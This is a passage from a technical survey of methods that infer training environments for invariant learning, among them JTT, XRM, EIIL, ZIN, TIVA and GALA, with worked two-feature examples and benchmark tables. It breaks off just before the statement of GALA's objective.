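The evidence for this assumption comes from swapping the two features. In one dataset of coloured digits, each digit appeared in its usual colour in 99% of the training images. A network trained to recognise the digit scored 50.3% on test images in which colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on such images. When the task was to recognise the colour, and the digit was the misleading feature, the networks scored 99.97% and 100%. Nam and colleagues found the same pattern with objects and image corruptions. In their experiments, a spurious feature seriously reduced accuracy only if it was easier to learn than the right one.

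*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar assumption but uses a simpler procedure, JTT. It trains an ordinary network for a limited number of steps, collects the examples that the network gets wrong, and trains a second network on data in which those examples appear $\lambda$ times each. In the two-bit example, if the first network follows colour, $\lambda = 0.85/0.15 \approx 5.7$ makes colour match the label exactly half the time in the new data, so colour no longer helps the second network predict the label. Shape still matches the label 75% of the time. If the first network follows shape, $\lambda = 3$ makes shape useless in the same way.

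On Waterbirds, the worst group made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the first network's errors. JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%. The researchers chose the number of steps and $\lambda$ using validation data with group labels. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5%.

*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) removed this need for group labels. XRM trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. If the network not trained on an example confidently predicts the wrong class, XRM is likely to replace the example's label with that prediction. For two classes, the probability of replacement is $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the network's confidence, so a mistake made with 90% confidence changes the label 80% of the time. Repeating this during training makes both networks rely increasingly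 on the same feature. XRM then puts the examples that either network gets wrong, judged by the original labels, into a separate environment. It chooses its settings by counting changed labels, on the assumption that confident mistakes, especially early ones, indicate spurious features because these are "often easier and faster to capture".

Group DRO's worst-group accuracy, averaged over four standard benchmarks, was 80.4% with XRM's environments and 80.5% with human group labels. JTT averaged 58.9% when it, like group DRO with XRM, had no group labels for validation.

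These assumptions are related but different. A fully trained reference model tends to rely on the most predictive feature, so EIIL with such a model needs the spurious feature to be more predictive than the invariant one. LfF, JTT and XRM need it to be easier to learn, and HRM needs it to be more variable. XRM could therefore work where EIIL fails if the spurious feature is easy to learn but less predictive than the invariant one.

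### Two criteria for inferred groups

Even a reference model that uses only spurious features may not produce useful environments. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives two criteria that the inferred groups must meet, assuming that the invariant and spurious features are independent given the label.

- **Falsity exposure:** if some function of the spurious features has the same relation to the label in every group, it must carry no information about the label.
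- **Label balance:** the proportions of the classes must be the same in every group.

If falsity exposure fails, some predictive function of the spurious features passes the invariance test, and the best invariant predictor uses it. If label balance fails, the more common class in a group becomes more likely at every value of the invariant feature. The invariant feature's relation to the label then differs between groups, so the invariance test wrongly rejects it.

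The first criterion can fail with just two spurious features. Suppose a coloured patch also predicts a digit's class, but less well than the digit's colour does, and is independent of that colour given the label. A reference model that uses both features follows colour whenever they disagree, so its errors are exactly the cases in which colour is wrong. The patch therefore matches the label equally often among the model's errors and its correct predictions, and an invariance method keeps it along with shape.

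Chen, Xiong and colleagues built such a dataset, on which a perfect shape classifier would score 75%. EIIL with IRM scored 50.6%, the same as ERM, when they chose settings by accuracy on data like the training data. Dividing the examples by whether colour truly matched the label gave 50.7%, so errors in the reference model did not cause the low score. The second criterion failed on MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The ratio of one class to the other was 2.87 in one of EIIL's groups and 0.17 in the other.

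Their own method, SCILL, divides the data until the reference model's output no longer predicts the label within any group, then reweights the examples to balance the classes. It scored 62.5% on the digits with two spurious features. On HANS, a test set that catches models relying on word overlap between sentences, it scored 69.1%, compared with 65.4% for EIIL. But the proof that SCILL removes spurious features requires a reference model that uses only those features, as does EIIL's Proposition 1.

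### The same pooled data with colour as the invariant feature

Lin and colleagues tested the premise by building MCOLOR, an image version of process 2 in the two-bit example, in which colour causes the label. MCOLOR therefore has the same pooled distribution of shape, colour and label as Colored MNIST. In both datasets, the spurious feature agrees with the label in only 10% of test examples.

| Method | Test accuracy, Colored MNIST | Test accuracy, MCOLOR | Follows shape, Colored MNIST | Follows shape, MCOLOR |
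|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% | 7% | 7% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% | 88% | 90% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% | 17% | 14% |
| IRM with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% | 87% | 0% |

The accuracies come from Lin and colleagues. The last two columns are estimates of how often each trained model follows shape when shape and colour indicate different classes. If a model does so in a fraction $s$ of these cases, and always predicts the class that both features indicate when they agree, its test accuracy is $0.10 + 0.65s$ on Colored MNIST and $0.85 - 0.75s$ on MCOLOR. Solving each equation for $s$ gives the estimates.

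For each method without environment labels, the two estimates are almost equal, as one would expect from identical pooled distributions.

ERM relies on colour, the stronger predictor in the pooled data, so its test accuracy is close to what colour alone would achieve. It scores 14.5% on Colored MNIST, where colour alone would score 10%, and 80.1% on MCOLOR, where colour alone would score 85%.

EIIL's reference model relies on colour in both datasets, so IRM learns to ignore colour in both. This is correct on Colored MNIST, where IRM reaches 67.2% accuracy, close to the 72.1% of a network trained on shape alone. On MCOLOR, colour is the invariant feature, and ignoring it lowers accuracy to 17.8%, far worse than guessing. The training accuracies, 72.5% and 74.0%, are too similar to show this difference.

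LfF should in principle have behaved like EIIL, but it mostly followed colour and failed on Colored MNIST, probably because of label noise. In the datasets of Nam and colleagues, the intended feature explains every label, so the second network can fit the difficult examples without misclassifying others. In Colored MNIST, shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time, and colour remains useful unless the weights are strong enough to cancel its advantage. LfF therefore reached 74.2% on MCOLOR only because it kept using colour.

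IRM with environment labels is the only method whose behaviour changes between the datasets. It follows shape in about 87% of disagreements on Colored MNIST but almost never on MCOLOR, because it can compare agreement rates between the true environments.

No single rule could match IRM on both tests. Even if a rule made the best choice for every combination of shape and colour, its accuracies on the two tests would total at most 115 percentage points. The total is 151 for IRM, 95 for ERM, 85 for EIIL and 95 for LfF.

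The criteria of Chen, Xiong and colleagues can't be used to distinguish the two cases from the data either. Dividing the examples by whether colour matches the label meets both criteria on Colored MNIST. On MCOLOR the same division violates the falsity exposure criterion, because shape is the spurious feature and matches the label 75% of the time in both groups. Checking this criterion requires already knowing which feature is spurious.

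Pezeshki and colleagues ran a similar test on XRM and added a second pair of datasets in which shape is the stronger predictor in the pooled data. The first two rows of this table share one pooled distribution, and the last two share another:

| Invariant feature | Pooled agreement, shape / colour | ERM | XRM with group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (Colored MNIST) | 75% / 85% | 37% | 71% |
| Colour (MCOLOR) | 75% / 85% | 85% | 57% |
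| Shape | 85% / 75% | 67% | 82% |
| Colour | 85% / 75% | 75% | 40% |

XRM did better than ERM when shape was the invariant feature and worse when colour was, regardless of which feature predicted the label better. This fits the assumption that the spurious feature is easier to learn, rather than more predictive. Pezeshki and colleagues conclude that a user can't determine from the training data alone whether to apply ERM or XRM.

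The individual numbers are harder to interpret than those of Lin and colleagues. The 115-point limit also applies to each pair of datasets here, but both methods exceed it on both pairs. Something besides the pooled training distribution must have influenced the results, possibly the way the researchers chose the settings.

### How often are spurious features easier to learn?

Environment inference can be useful even if it fails on MCOLOR. If spurious features in real data are usually easier to learn than invariant ones, a method that rejects easy features will usually help. Nam and colleagues' swapping experiment strengthens this defence, because it suggests that a spurious feature that is hard to learn does little damage. Someone who has seen an ordinary classifier fail in a new hospital therefore has some reason to think it learned an easy spurious feature, and to try EIIL or XRM. But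 that failure is information about another environment, which the pooled training data didn't contain.

Success on benchmarks is also weak evidence of how common easily learned spurious features are. Researchers choose benchmark datasets largely because ordinary training fails on them, so the spurious feature is one that networks readily learn. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes a standard setting in which the right features predict the label perfectly but are assumed to be harder to learn.

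There seems to be no published count of how often the assumption holds in data not selected for this purpose. The closest evidence is in *Complexity Matters*, where Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) varied the difficulty of spurious and right features. They found that in the usual benchmarks the spurious features are much simpler than the right ones, so networks learn the two in separate phases. On datasets with this property, JTT picked out the examples in which the spurious correlation fails. So did SPARE, a method from *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) that infers groups early in training.

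The methods did much worse when the two features were closer in difficulty and the network learned them at the same time. The overlap between the inferred and true minority groups, measured as the number of examples in both divided by the number in either, stayed below 0.5. Giving the inferred group more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy.

Theory also supports the assumption in particular cases. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a label that depends on whether two bits are equal, with a third bit as the spurious feature. They prove that a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent learns the third bit first, and exponentially fast. If the share of examples that contradict this bit shrinks quickly enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy on those examples approaches zero. The proof covers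 a case where the spurious feature is simpler than the right one by construction, and they describe JTT's general assumption as lacking theoretical justification.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives an explicit condition for its own model. The network learns the spurious feature faster early in training if

$$\beta^s (2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c,$$

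where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and the right feature, and $\alpha$ reflects how common the spurious correlation is. At $\alpha = 0.85$, the spurious feature must be more than 1.4 times as strong as the right one. Nothing in the definition of a spurious feature ensures this.

The optimiser used to train the reference model could also affect how the data is divided. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that, on data with simple spurious features and complex right ones, models trained with Adam used the right features more than models trained with stochastic gradient descent did.

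The spurious feature is also not always the stronger one. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured how much information features carry about the label. In RAVDESS, a collection of acted emotional expressions, facial expressions and irrelevant visual details were about equally informative. In MM-IMDb, a dataset of film genres, some irrelevant features were more informative than several relevant ones.

Newer methods have raised benchmark scores but still need an assumption. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much closer each example lies to the average representation of its own class than to that of the other class, and splits the data at the median of this margin. It computes the margin with the network being trained instead of a separate reference model. Its average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, against 83.9% for the best comparable method. The proof that low-margin examples are the ones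 that contradict the spurious feature assumes that invariant and spurious features are sufficiently distinguishable, and *ProME* also uses group labels in its validation data.

*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) reports gains of 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points over earlier methods without group labels on four benchmarks, including Waterbirds and a coloured version of MNIST. Ordinary training is already known to rely on the spurious feature in Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, so gains there measure how well a method works when its assumption holds.

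## Using an auxiliary variable to divide the data

Data often come with extra records, such as the time of a photograph or the coordinates of a satellite reading. These records may contain information about how conditions changed during collection, even though they are not environment labels. Lin and colleagues use such a record as an auxiliary variable, $Z$, to divide pooled data into environments. Their method, ZIN, uses $P(X, Y, Z)$ instead of $P(X, Y)$, so the impossibility result for pooled input–label pairs no longer applies directly. Whether ZIN finds the invariant features depends on how $Z$ relates to the label.

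### How ZIN divides the data

ZIN learns a function $\rho$ that turns each $z_i$ into $K$ weights between 0 and 1, which add up to 1. The weight $\rho_k(z_i)$ is the share of example $i$ that goes to environment $k$. The loss of a predictor $f$ in that environment is

$$R_k(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \rho_k(z_i)\, \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

There is one shared classifier $w$ on top of the representation $\Phi$, and a separate classifier $w_k$ for each environment. The full objective is

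$$\min_{w,\,\Phi}\; \max_{\rho,\, w_1, \dots, w_K} \; R(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl[ R_k(w \circ \Phi) - R_k(w_k \circ \Phi) \bigr],$$

where $R$ is the ordinary loss on all the data. Each bracket measures how much the loss in one environment falls when a classifier fitted to that environment replaces the shared one. If $\Phi$ keeps only stable features, the separate classifiers have no advantage and the penalty is zero. The maximisation looks for the split that makes the features in $\Phi$ look as unstable as possible, while the minimisation looks for a representation that predicts well even against that split.

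With cross-entropy loss, unlimited data and flexible classifiers, the objective for a given $\Phi$ becomes

$$H(Y \mid \Phi(X)) + \lambda \max_\rho \bigl[ H(Y \mid \Phi(X)) - H(Y \mid \Phi(X), \rho(Z)) \bigr].$$

Here $H$ is conditional entropy, the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once we know the quantities after the bar. The penalty is therefore how much learning the environment reduces our uncertainty about the label when we already know the chosen features.

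EIIL also looks for a split with a large penalty, but it can assign each example separately, whereas ZIN has to assign examples with the same $Z$ in the same way. ZIN's guarantee comes from this restriction.

The software simplifies the objective by replacing the brackets with squared gradients, as IRMv1 does, and by working in two stages. First it trains an ordinary model while $\rho$ learns the split that penalises that model most. Then it freezes the split and trains the invariant model. The theorems concern the full objective, which penalises each candidate representation using the split that is worst for that representation.

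### Two conditions on the auxiliary variable

Let $X_v$ be the invariant features. Lin and colleagues require the following:

- **Condition 1:** $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$ for every function $\rho$. Once we know the invariant features, $Z$ tells us nothing more about the label.
- **Condition 2:** for every spurious feature $X_s^k$, some $\rho$ gives $H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C$, where $C$ is a positive constant. Some split by $Z$ exposes the feature's instability.

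A true environment label meets Condition 1 if no environment acts on the label's own mechanism, an assumption Patel calls modularity. An arbitrary $Z$ may not meet Condition 1.

The two conditions are sufficient when ZIN selects features from a list (Theorem 2). By Condition 1, $X_v$ has no penalty, so its total is $H(Y \mid X_v)$, which is at most $H(Y)$. Any set that contains a spurious feature has a positive penalty, so its total exceeds $H(Y)$ when $\lambda$ is large enough. Leaving out an invariant feature also raises the total, because the predictions get worse and the penalty is already zero.

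This argument needs two further assumptions. Every feature must add some information about the label that the others lack, and combining a spurious feature with others must preserve at least a fraction $\delta$ of its penalty. Under these assumptions, and with perfectly flexible classifiers, the argument holds for any $\lambda$ above $H(Y)/(\delta C)$.

The assumption about $\delta$ is stronger than it looks. It fails in the earlier example where the environments differed only in how common each shape was. If $Z$ is the true environment, both conditions hold there, but shape and colour together are stable, so using both incurs no penalty and ZIN keeps colour. Lin and colleagues expect the assumption to hold in most cases and mention a different exception, a label that the invariant features determine completely.

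The two conditions are also necessary. If Condition 2 fails, some spurious feature looks stable under every split, so ZIN can improve its predictions by adding it without a penalty. If Condition 1 fails, the invariant features themselves are penalized, and for a large enough $\lambda$ another set of features has a lower total loss. With a moderate $\lambda$, though, a $Z$ that contains only a little information about the label may do no harm.

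Lin and colleagues extend the theory to linear combinations of features, using the "general position" condition of Arjovsky and colleagues. That condition can require many environments, such as the 14 in the earlier example with ten inputs, whereas ZIN's experiments use two by default. Lin and colleagues report that the number of environments made little difference, but their guarantee doesn't cover the default of two. There is also no guarantee for nonlinear representations.

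### A worked example with the true environments

The following calculation, which is an addition to Lin and colleagues' paper, uses process 1 of the two-bit example, where shape $X_1$ causes the label and colour $X_2$ matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. If $Z$ is the true environment, the best split separates the two environments, because no other function of $Z$ contains more information.

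For colour, the pooled agreement rate of 85% gives an entropy of 0.610 bits. Within the two environments the entropies are 0.722 and 0.469 bits, with an average of 0.595, so the penalty is about 0.014 bits. The table gives the total for each set of features at three penalty weights:

| Features | $H(Y \mid \text{features})$ | Penalty | Total, $\lambda = 10$ | Total, $\lambda = 20$ | Total, $\lambda = 30$ |
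|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| $X_1$ | 0.811 | 0 | 0.811 | **0.811** | **0.811** |
| $X_2$ | 0.610 | 0.0144 | 0.754 | 0.897 | 1.041 |
| Both | 0.511 | 0.0123 | **0.635** | **0.758** | 0.881 |

Using both features together gives the lowest total at $\lambda = 10$ and still does at $\lambda = 20$ (0.758). $X_1$ has a lower total than $X_2$ only if $\lambda$ exceeds $(0.811 - 0.610)/0.0144$, or about 14.0, and a lower total than both features together only if $\lambda$ exceeds $(0.811 - 0.511)/0.0123$, or about 24.3. The general bound $H(Y)/(\delta C)$ gives a more conservative threshold of about 81.

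Under process 2, where colour causes the label, colour has no penalty in the true environments, and it beats the pair once $\lambda$ exceeds about 17.5. Setting $\lambda = 30$ therefore selects the right feature under both processes, which no method can do from the pooled pairs alone.

### Splits that use the label

Suppose $\rho$ puts all examples with label 0 in one environment and all those with label 1 in the other. The environment then determines the label, so $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = 0$ and the penalty for the invariant features is $H(Y \mid X_v)$, which violates Condition 1. In the example, the penalty for $X_1$ is 0.811 bits.

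Corollary 1 applies this argument to three choices of $Z$: the label itself, the pair $(X, Y)$, and the index of each example in the dataset. Even with only the index, a sufficiently flexible function can sort the examples by label. The full objective then equals $(1 + \lambda)H(Y \mid S)$ for every set of features $S$, which is lowest for the most predictive set. Minimizing it therefore selects the same features as ordinary training.

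Lin and colleagues count EIIL as a case of this corollary because it assigns each example separately. EIIL breaks Condition 1, but it fixes its split using one reference model rather than solving the full objective, so it can succeed when that model relies on the spurious feature.

A simulation shows the effect of different choices of $Z$. Each example has two map coordinates, and the spurious correlation changes only along the second. The invariant feature predicts the label correctly 80% of the time, and accuracy is measured in four test environments:

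| Auxiliary variable | Mean accuracy | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Second coordinate | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| First coordinate | 56.3% | 16.8% |
| Inputs $X$ | 59.9% | 26.0% |
| Inputs and label $(X, Y)$ | 71.1% | 58.9% |

The first coordinate violates Condition 2 and gives almost the same result as ERM, whose worst accuracy was 16.6%. The inputs violate Condition 1 because they include the spurious feature, which adds information about the label beyond what the invariant feature provides. With $(X, Y)$ as the auxiliary variable, ZIN's software does about as well as EIIL, whose worst accuracy was 58.7%. This is as expected, since both methods fix a split based on an ordinary model.

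### Results with time, place and annotations

In a simulation of change over time, the invariant feature predicted the label correctly in 90% of cases throughout. The spurious feature did so in 99.9% of cases in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. With time as $Z$, ZIN had a worst test accuracy of 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for IRM with the true environments, 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for EIIL. In the hardest version, the invariant feature was correct in 80% of cases, and the spurious feature's rate fell only from 99.9% to 90%. ZIN reached 64.7%, close to IRM's 65.3%, while ERM fell to 7.6%.

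These simulations meet both conditions by design, but real datasets are not guaranteed to. To predict house prices, Lin and colleagues trained models on houses built between 1900 and 1950, tested them on houses built between 1950 and 2000, and used the year of construction as $Z$. They normalised prices within each year, which removes the general rise in prices from the label. ZIN's mean squared error in the worst test period was 0.48, compared with 0.67 for ERM and 0.68 for IRM. IRM's environments were five ten-year periods chosen by hand, so its result doesn't show how well it could perform with the right division.

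The task in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is to detect smiling. The researchers selected the data so that gender predicts smiling in training. They withheld the gender annotation from ZIN and gave it up to seven others: young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under eyes and chubby. Worst accuracy was 47.6% for ERM and also for ZIN with one annotation. ZIN reached 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with all seven. IRM reached 75.0% using gender to define the environments.

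The gain from more annotations fits Condition 2, since several traits together indicate gender better than one does. Condition 1 is more doubtful. A smile raises the cheeks, so annotators may mark high cheekbones more often on smiling faces, which would make that annotation partly an effect of the label. ZIN's improvement suggests that any such violation was too small to outweigh the benefit, but it doesn't show that the condition held.

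The land cover task is to classify vegetation and other surfaces from satellite readings, with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa. ZIN scored 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate variables, while ERM scored 58.3% and EIIL 64.8%. Lin and colleagues say ZIN did worse with climate variables because climate helps predict land cover, which violates their conditions. ERM's results give this explanation some support. Adding climate to its inputs raised accuracy outside Africa from 75.9% to 76.6%, but lowered it in Africa to 54.8%.

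### Choosing an auxiliary variable

Lin and colleagues recommend using as much auxiliary information as possible, provided that the invariant features block every causal path between $Z$ and the label. The season could qualify if it affects a photograph's background but not the object's label. A direct cause or direct effect of the label can't qualify, because it contains information about the label that the invariant features lack. A variable with no connection to the label or the features meets Condition 1 but can't help identify the invariant features.

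A variable with many values can also leave too few examples in each environment. If every example has its own timestamp, treating each time as an environment leaves one example per environment. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) divided the two environments of Colored MNIST into ever smaller ones while keeping the total at 50,000 examples. With 1,024 environments of about 49 examples each, IRMv1's accuracy fell to 50.4%, no better than guessing, because the noise in each small environment hid the real differences between environments.

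ZIN avoids this by merging times into a few groups, but a very flexible $\rho$ could use unique timestamps as an index and sort the training examples by label. $\rho$ therefore has to be too simple to memorise the examples. *Continuous Invariance Learning* reverses the comparison by testing whether the label helps predict the time once the features are known, which allows it to use all the examples in each class at once. It scored 67.2% with the same 1,024 environments.

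### Looking for the auxiliary variable among the inputs

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, try to avoid having to choose $Z$ separately. Their method, TIVA, searches for attributes of the input that are independent of the label, uses them to split the data, and then applies the same objective as ZIN. The theorem supporting TIVA assumes that such attributes exist and that splitting on them exposes every spurious feature.

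TIVA also assumes faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects the causal graph and not an exact cancellation. It implies that an attribute that is independent of the label can't be an effect of it. Once we know the direct causes of the label, a variable that isn't an effect of the label gives no further information about it, so Condition 1 holds.

The faithfulness assumption adds information that the pooled distribution lacks. Suppose an attribute $W$ is related to colour but independent of the label. If colour caused the label, $W$ would also be related to the label unless the effects cancelled exactly. A learner who assumes faithfulness rules out such cancellations and can conclude that colour does not cause the label.

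The two-bit example contains no such attribute, because shape and colour both predict the label. The version of TIVA that selects existing attributes therefore cannot split the data. A second version constructs new attributes from the inputs. The only nontrivial one that is independent of the label is whether $X_1$ and $X_2$ agree, which they do 67.5% of the time for either label.

Splitting on agreement makes each feature look unstable. When the features agree, both are right 94.4% of the time. When they disagree, $X_1$ is right 34.6% of the time and $X_2$ 65.4%. The penalties are 0.300 bits for $X_1$ and 0.098 for $X_2$, but zero for the pair, because the two features determine whether they agree. The pair also has the lowest entropy, so the objective keeps both features at any penalty weight, under both processes.

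This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the example violates faithfulness. In process 1, colour is an effect of the label, so agreement between shape and colour is also an effect of the label. Yet this agreement is independent of the label, because the two features' relations to the label cancel exactly. Such cancellations are easy to construct. If two features and a continuous label are jointly Gaussian, some weighted combination of the features is always uncorrelated with the label, and therefore independent of it. A method that searches for independent combinations is likely to find these.

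Requiring independence from the label is also stricter than Condition 1. If the environments differ in how common each shape is, the class proportions differ too. The environment label then depends on $Y$, so TIVA would reject it, even though it adds no information about $Y$ once the shape is known.

Tan and colleagues' simulations include time among the inputs, so the method can find it there. When they replaced time with random noise, accuracy fell to about the level of ERM. Results on real data vary. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, ran several of the methods again:

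| Method | CelebA, worst accuracy: original | CelebA: 2026 | Land cover, Africa: original | Land cover: 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.6% | 47.1% | 58.3% | 58.4% |
| EIIL | 50.5% | 49.5% | 64.8% | 60.2% |
| ZIN | 67.3% | 65.7% | 66.1% | 62.3% |
| TIVA | 60.3% | 59.4% | 68.3% | 52.6% |
| IRM with environment labels | 75.0% | 72.2% | – | – |

The CelebA results are similar in both sets of experiments. On land cover, TIVA went from the best of these methods to the worst, below ERM. ZIN still beat ERM, but by less. Tan and colleagues had suggested using location as the independent attribute, but latitude is hardly independent of land cover.

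### Checking the conditions

Shuffling $Z$ among the examples tests whether it contributes anything. Wang and colleagues did this with an IRM-type method. On house prices, shuffling the year of construction raised the mean squared error from 0.48 to 0.70. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, shuffling six auxiliary variables left accuracy unchanged at 83.2%, so they can't explain the method's performance there. But the test doesn't show that $Z$ exposes every spurious feature, or that it doesn't affect the invariant ones.

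Condition 1 is harder to check, because it refers to the invariant features that the method is supposed to find. An extension of the two-bit example, not in Lin and colleagues' paper, shows the problem. In process 2, someone sorts cards by ink colour and makes mistakes 15% of the time. Suppose an inspector then puts each card in one of two trays, and let $Z$ be the tray. Correctly sorted cards go into tray 2 with probability 9/17, and wrongly sorted cards with probability 1/3.

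Colour now matches the label for 80% of the cards in tray 1 and 90% of those in tray 2, while shape matches it for 75% in both. The joint distribution of $X_1$, $X_2$, $Y$ and $Z$ is the same as in process 1 with $Z$ as the true environment. With a large enough penalty weight, ZIN selects shape in both cases. This is right for process 1 but wrong for the cards, where colour causes the label and the tray carries information about sorting mistakes. Condition 1 holds only for process 1, and no test on the four variables can distinguish the two cases.

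*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes a related check, which compares how much information the environment contains about the label and about an ordinary model's predictions. If the difference is near zero, the link between environment and label is supposed to run through the inputs. The difference was within 0.003 of zero on three of four benchmarks. In the card example it is exactly zero, because the tray is independent of both the label and the colour-based predictions. The check concerns all the inputs together, not just the direct causes as in Condition 1.

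Chen and colleagues therefore describe ZIN's requirements as "unverifiable without more assumptions". Knowing how the data arose can supply those assumptions. If somebody recorded $Z$ before the label existed, $Z$ can't be an effect of the label. This would rule out the inspector's trays. $Z$ could still directly cause the label, as when a clinic changes its diagnostic criteria on a certain date.

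When the environments are known, the corresponding assumption is that no intervention acts on the label. Peters and colleagues are more optimistic about this assumption, and say that researchers can often verify it in applications. In their gene-deletion data, for instance, the experimenters know which gene they removed and can check that it wasn't the gene whose activity they want to predict. Researchers have no such record of what a house's year of construction or a photograph's location changed.

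## Assumptions about correlation strength: the case of graphs

A learner without a suitable auxiliary variable can instead assume something about how strongly each feature predicts the label. Chen and colleagues took this approach for graphs, where they consider environment labels and auxiliary records expensive to obtain. They propose two assumptions, which exclude one special case. They say that these assumptions resolve Lin and colleagues' counterexample, but both processes in the counterexample satisfy them.

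### Graphs made of two pieces

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In graph classification, a neural network learns to predict a label for each graph, such as whether a molecule binds to a certain protein. Chen and colleagues assume that one part of each graph, the invariant subgraph $G_c$, has a stable relation to the label, while the rest, the spurious subgraph $G_s$, has a relation to the label that changes between environments. In a molecule, the invariant part might be a small functional group such as –OH, and the spurious part might be the scaffold, the larger framework it is attached to.

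Their test case, the two-piece graph, is the two-bit example in another form. Each environment has two error rates, $\alpha$ and $\beta_e$, and produces a graph in three steps:

1. Draw the label $Y$, which is −1 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Choose $G_c$ from two possible pieces, one for each label, and pick the wrong one with probability $\alpha$. Choose $G_s$ from another two pieces in the same way, with error rate $\beta_e$.
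3. Join the two pieces at random.

Only $\beta_e$ varies between environments, so the pair $(\alpha, \beta_e)$ fully describes an environment. The training environments of process 1 are $(0.25, 0.2)$ and $(0.25, 0.1)$, and an equal mixture of them is $(0.25, 0.15)$.

### Generating environments from a wrong first guess

Some graph methods try to compensate for missing environments by creating new ones. DIR and GREA, for example, first estimate which part of each graph is invariant. They then attach the estimated invariant part of one graph to the estimated spurious part of another, and give the new graph the first graph's label.

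If the estimate is correct, this turns $(0.25, 0.15)$ into $(0.25, 0.5)$. The spurious piece now comes from a random graph, so it matches the label half the time and is useless for prediction. If the estimate is reversed, the result is $(0.5, 0.15)$, as Chen and colleagues prove in their Proposition 3.2. The spurious piece keeps its own label and still matches it 85% of the time, while the invariant piece comes from a random graph, so the new data contain none of the true signal.

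The estimate is likely to be wrong in this example, because the spurious piece predicts the label better in the pooled data and ordinary training favours the better predictor. Generating environments this way amplifies the initial estimate, whether it is right or wrong.

### A tie in the pooled data

Inferring the environment labels has a different problem, which is that the same pooled data can come from environments with different invariant features. Chen and colleagues use the environments $(0.2, 0.1)$ and $(0.2, 0.3)$, which a learner with environment labels can easily compare. Pooling them gives $(0.2, 0.2)$, where both pieces match the label 80% of the time. If the roles are exchanged, the second piece has a constant error rate of 0.2 and the first has error rates of 0.1 and 0.3. The pooled data are the same, but the second piece is now the invariant one. Chen and colleagues conclude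 in Proposition 3.4 that any learning algorithm must fail in one of the two cases.

The two pieces have equal error rates in this example, but the proof in the appendix doesn't require this. It works for any pooled pair $(\alpha, \beta)$, whether $(0.2, 0.2)$ or $(0.25, 0.15)$. The pair could come from environments that vary only in the second error rate or only in the first.

### Variation sufficiency and variation consistency

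The first assumption, variation sufficiency, is that for every spurious subgraph $G_s$, $P(Y \mid G_s)$ differs between at least two training environments, while $P(Y \mid G_c)$ stays the same. It has the same role as descendant activation in Patel's theorem, and without it, even a learner with environment labels can fail.

The second assumption, variation consistency, concerns the hidden variables $C$ and $S$ that generate the two subgraphs. It requires

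$$H(C \mid Y) \neq H(S \mid Y)$$

in every training environment. For two-piece graphs with error rates below ½, a lower entropy means a stronger link to the label, so the condition amounts to $\alpha \neq \beta_e$.

Taken literally, this assumption doesn't exclude the tied example, because 0.2 differs from both 0.1 and 0.3. But Chen and colleagues explain that mixing the environments should preserve the relation between the two strengths, which implies that the same piece must be the stronger predictor in every environment. The discussion below uses this stricter reading, under which the average of the $\beta_e$ always lies on the same side of $\alpha$, so a tie can't occur.

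They argue from chemistry that, given how people collect molecular data, a functional group and a scaffold are unlikely to switch order in how strongly they relate to the label. This may well be true of many datasets, but pooled data can't confirm it. The pair $(0.25, 0.15)$ could also come from pooling $(0.25, 0.3)$ and $(0.25, 0)$, where the order reverses. The objection that Chen and colleagues make to ZIN's requirements therefore applies to variation consistency too.

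### CIGA, DisC and GALA

Two earlier methods make opposite assumptions about whether invariant or spurious features predict the label more strongly. CIGA looks for a subgraph of limited size that is as similar as possible among graphs with the same label. In the pooled two-bit data, two random examples from one class have the same colour with probability $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 74.5\%$ and the same shape with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$, so CIGA would keep colour, the stronger predictor. DisC treats the pattern that a network learns first as spurious and tries to predict the label from the rest of the graph.

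Chen and colleagues designed GALA (Graph invAriant Learning Assistant) to work in both cases. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, called the assistant, on the pooled data.
2. Put the graphs that the assistant classifies correctly in a positive set and the others in a negative set.
3. Train a network that selects a subgraph and predicts the label from it. A penalty encourages the selected subgraphs to be similar for graphs that have the same label but come from opposite sets.

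The formal objective is

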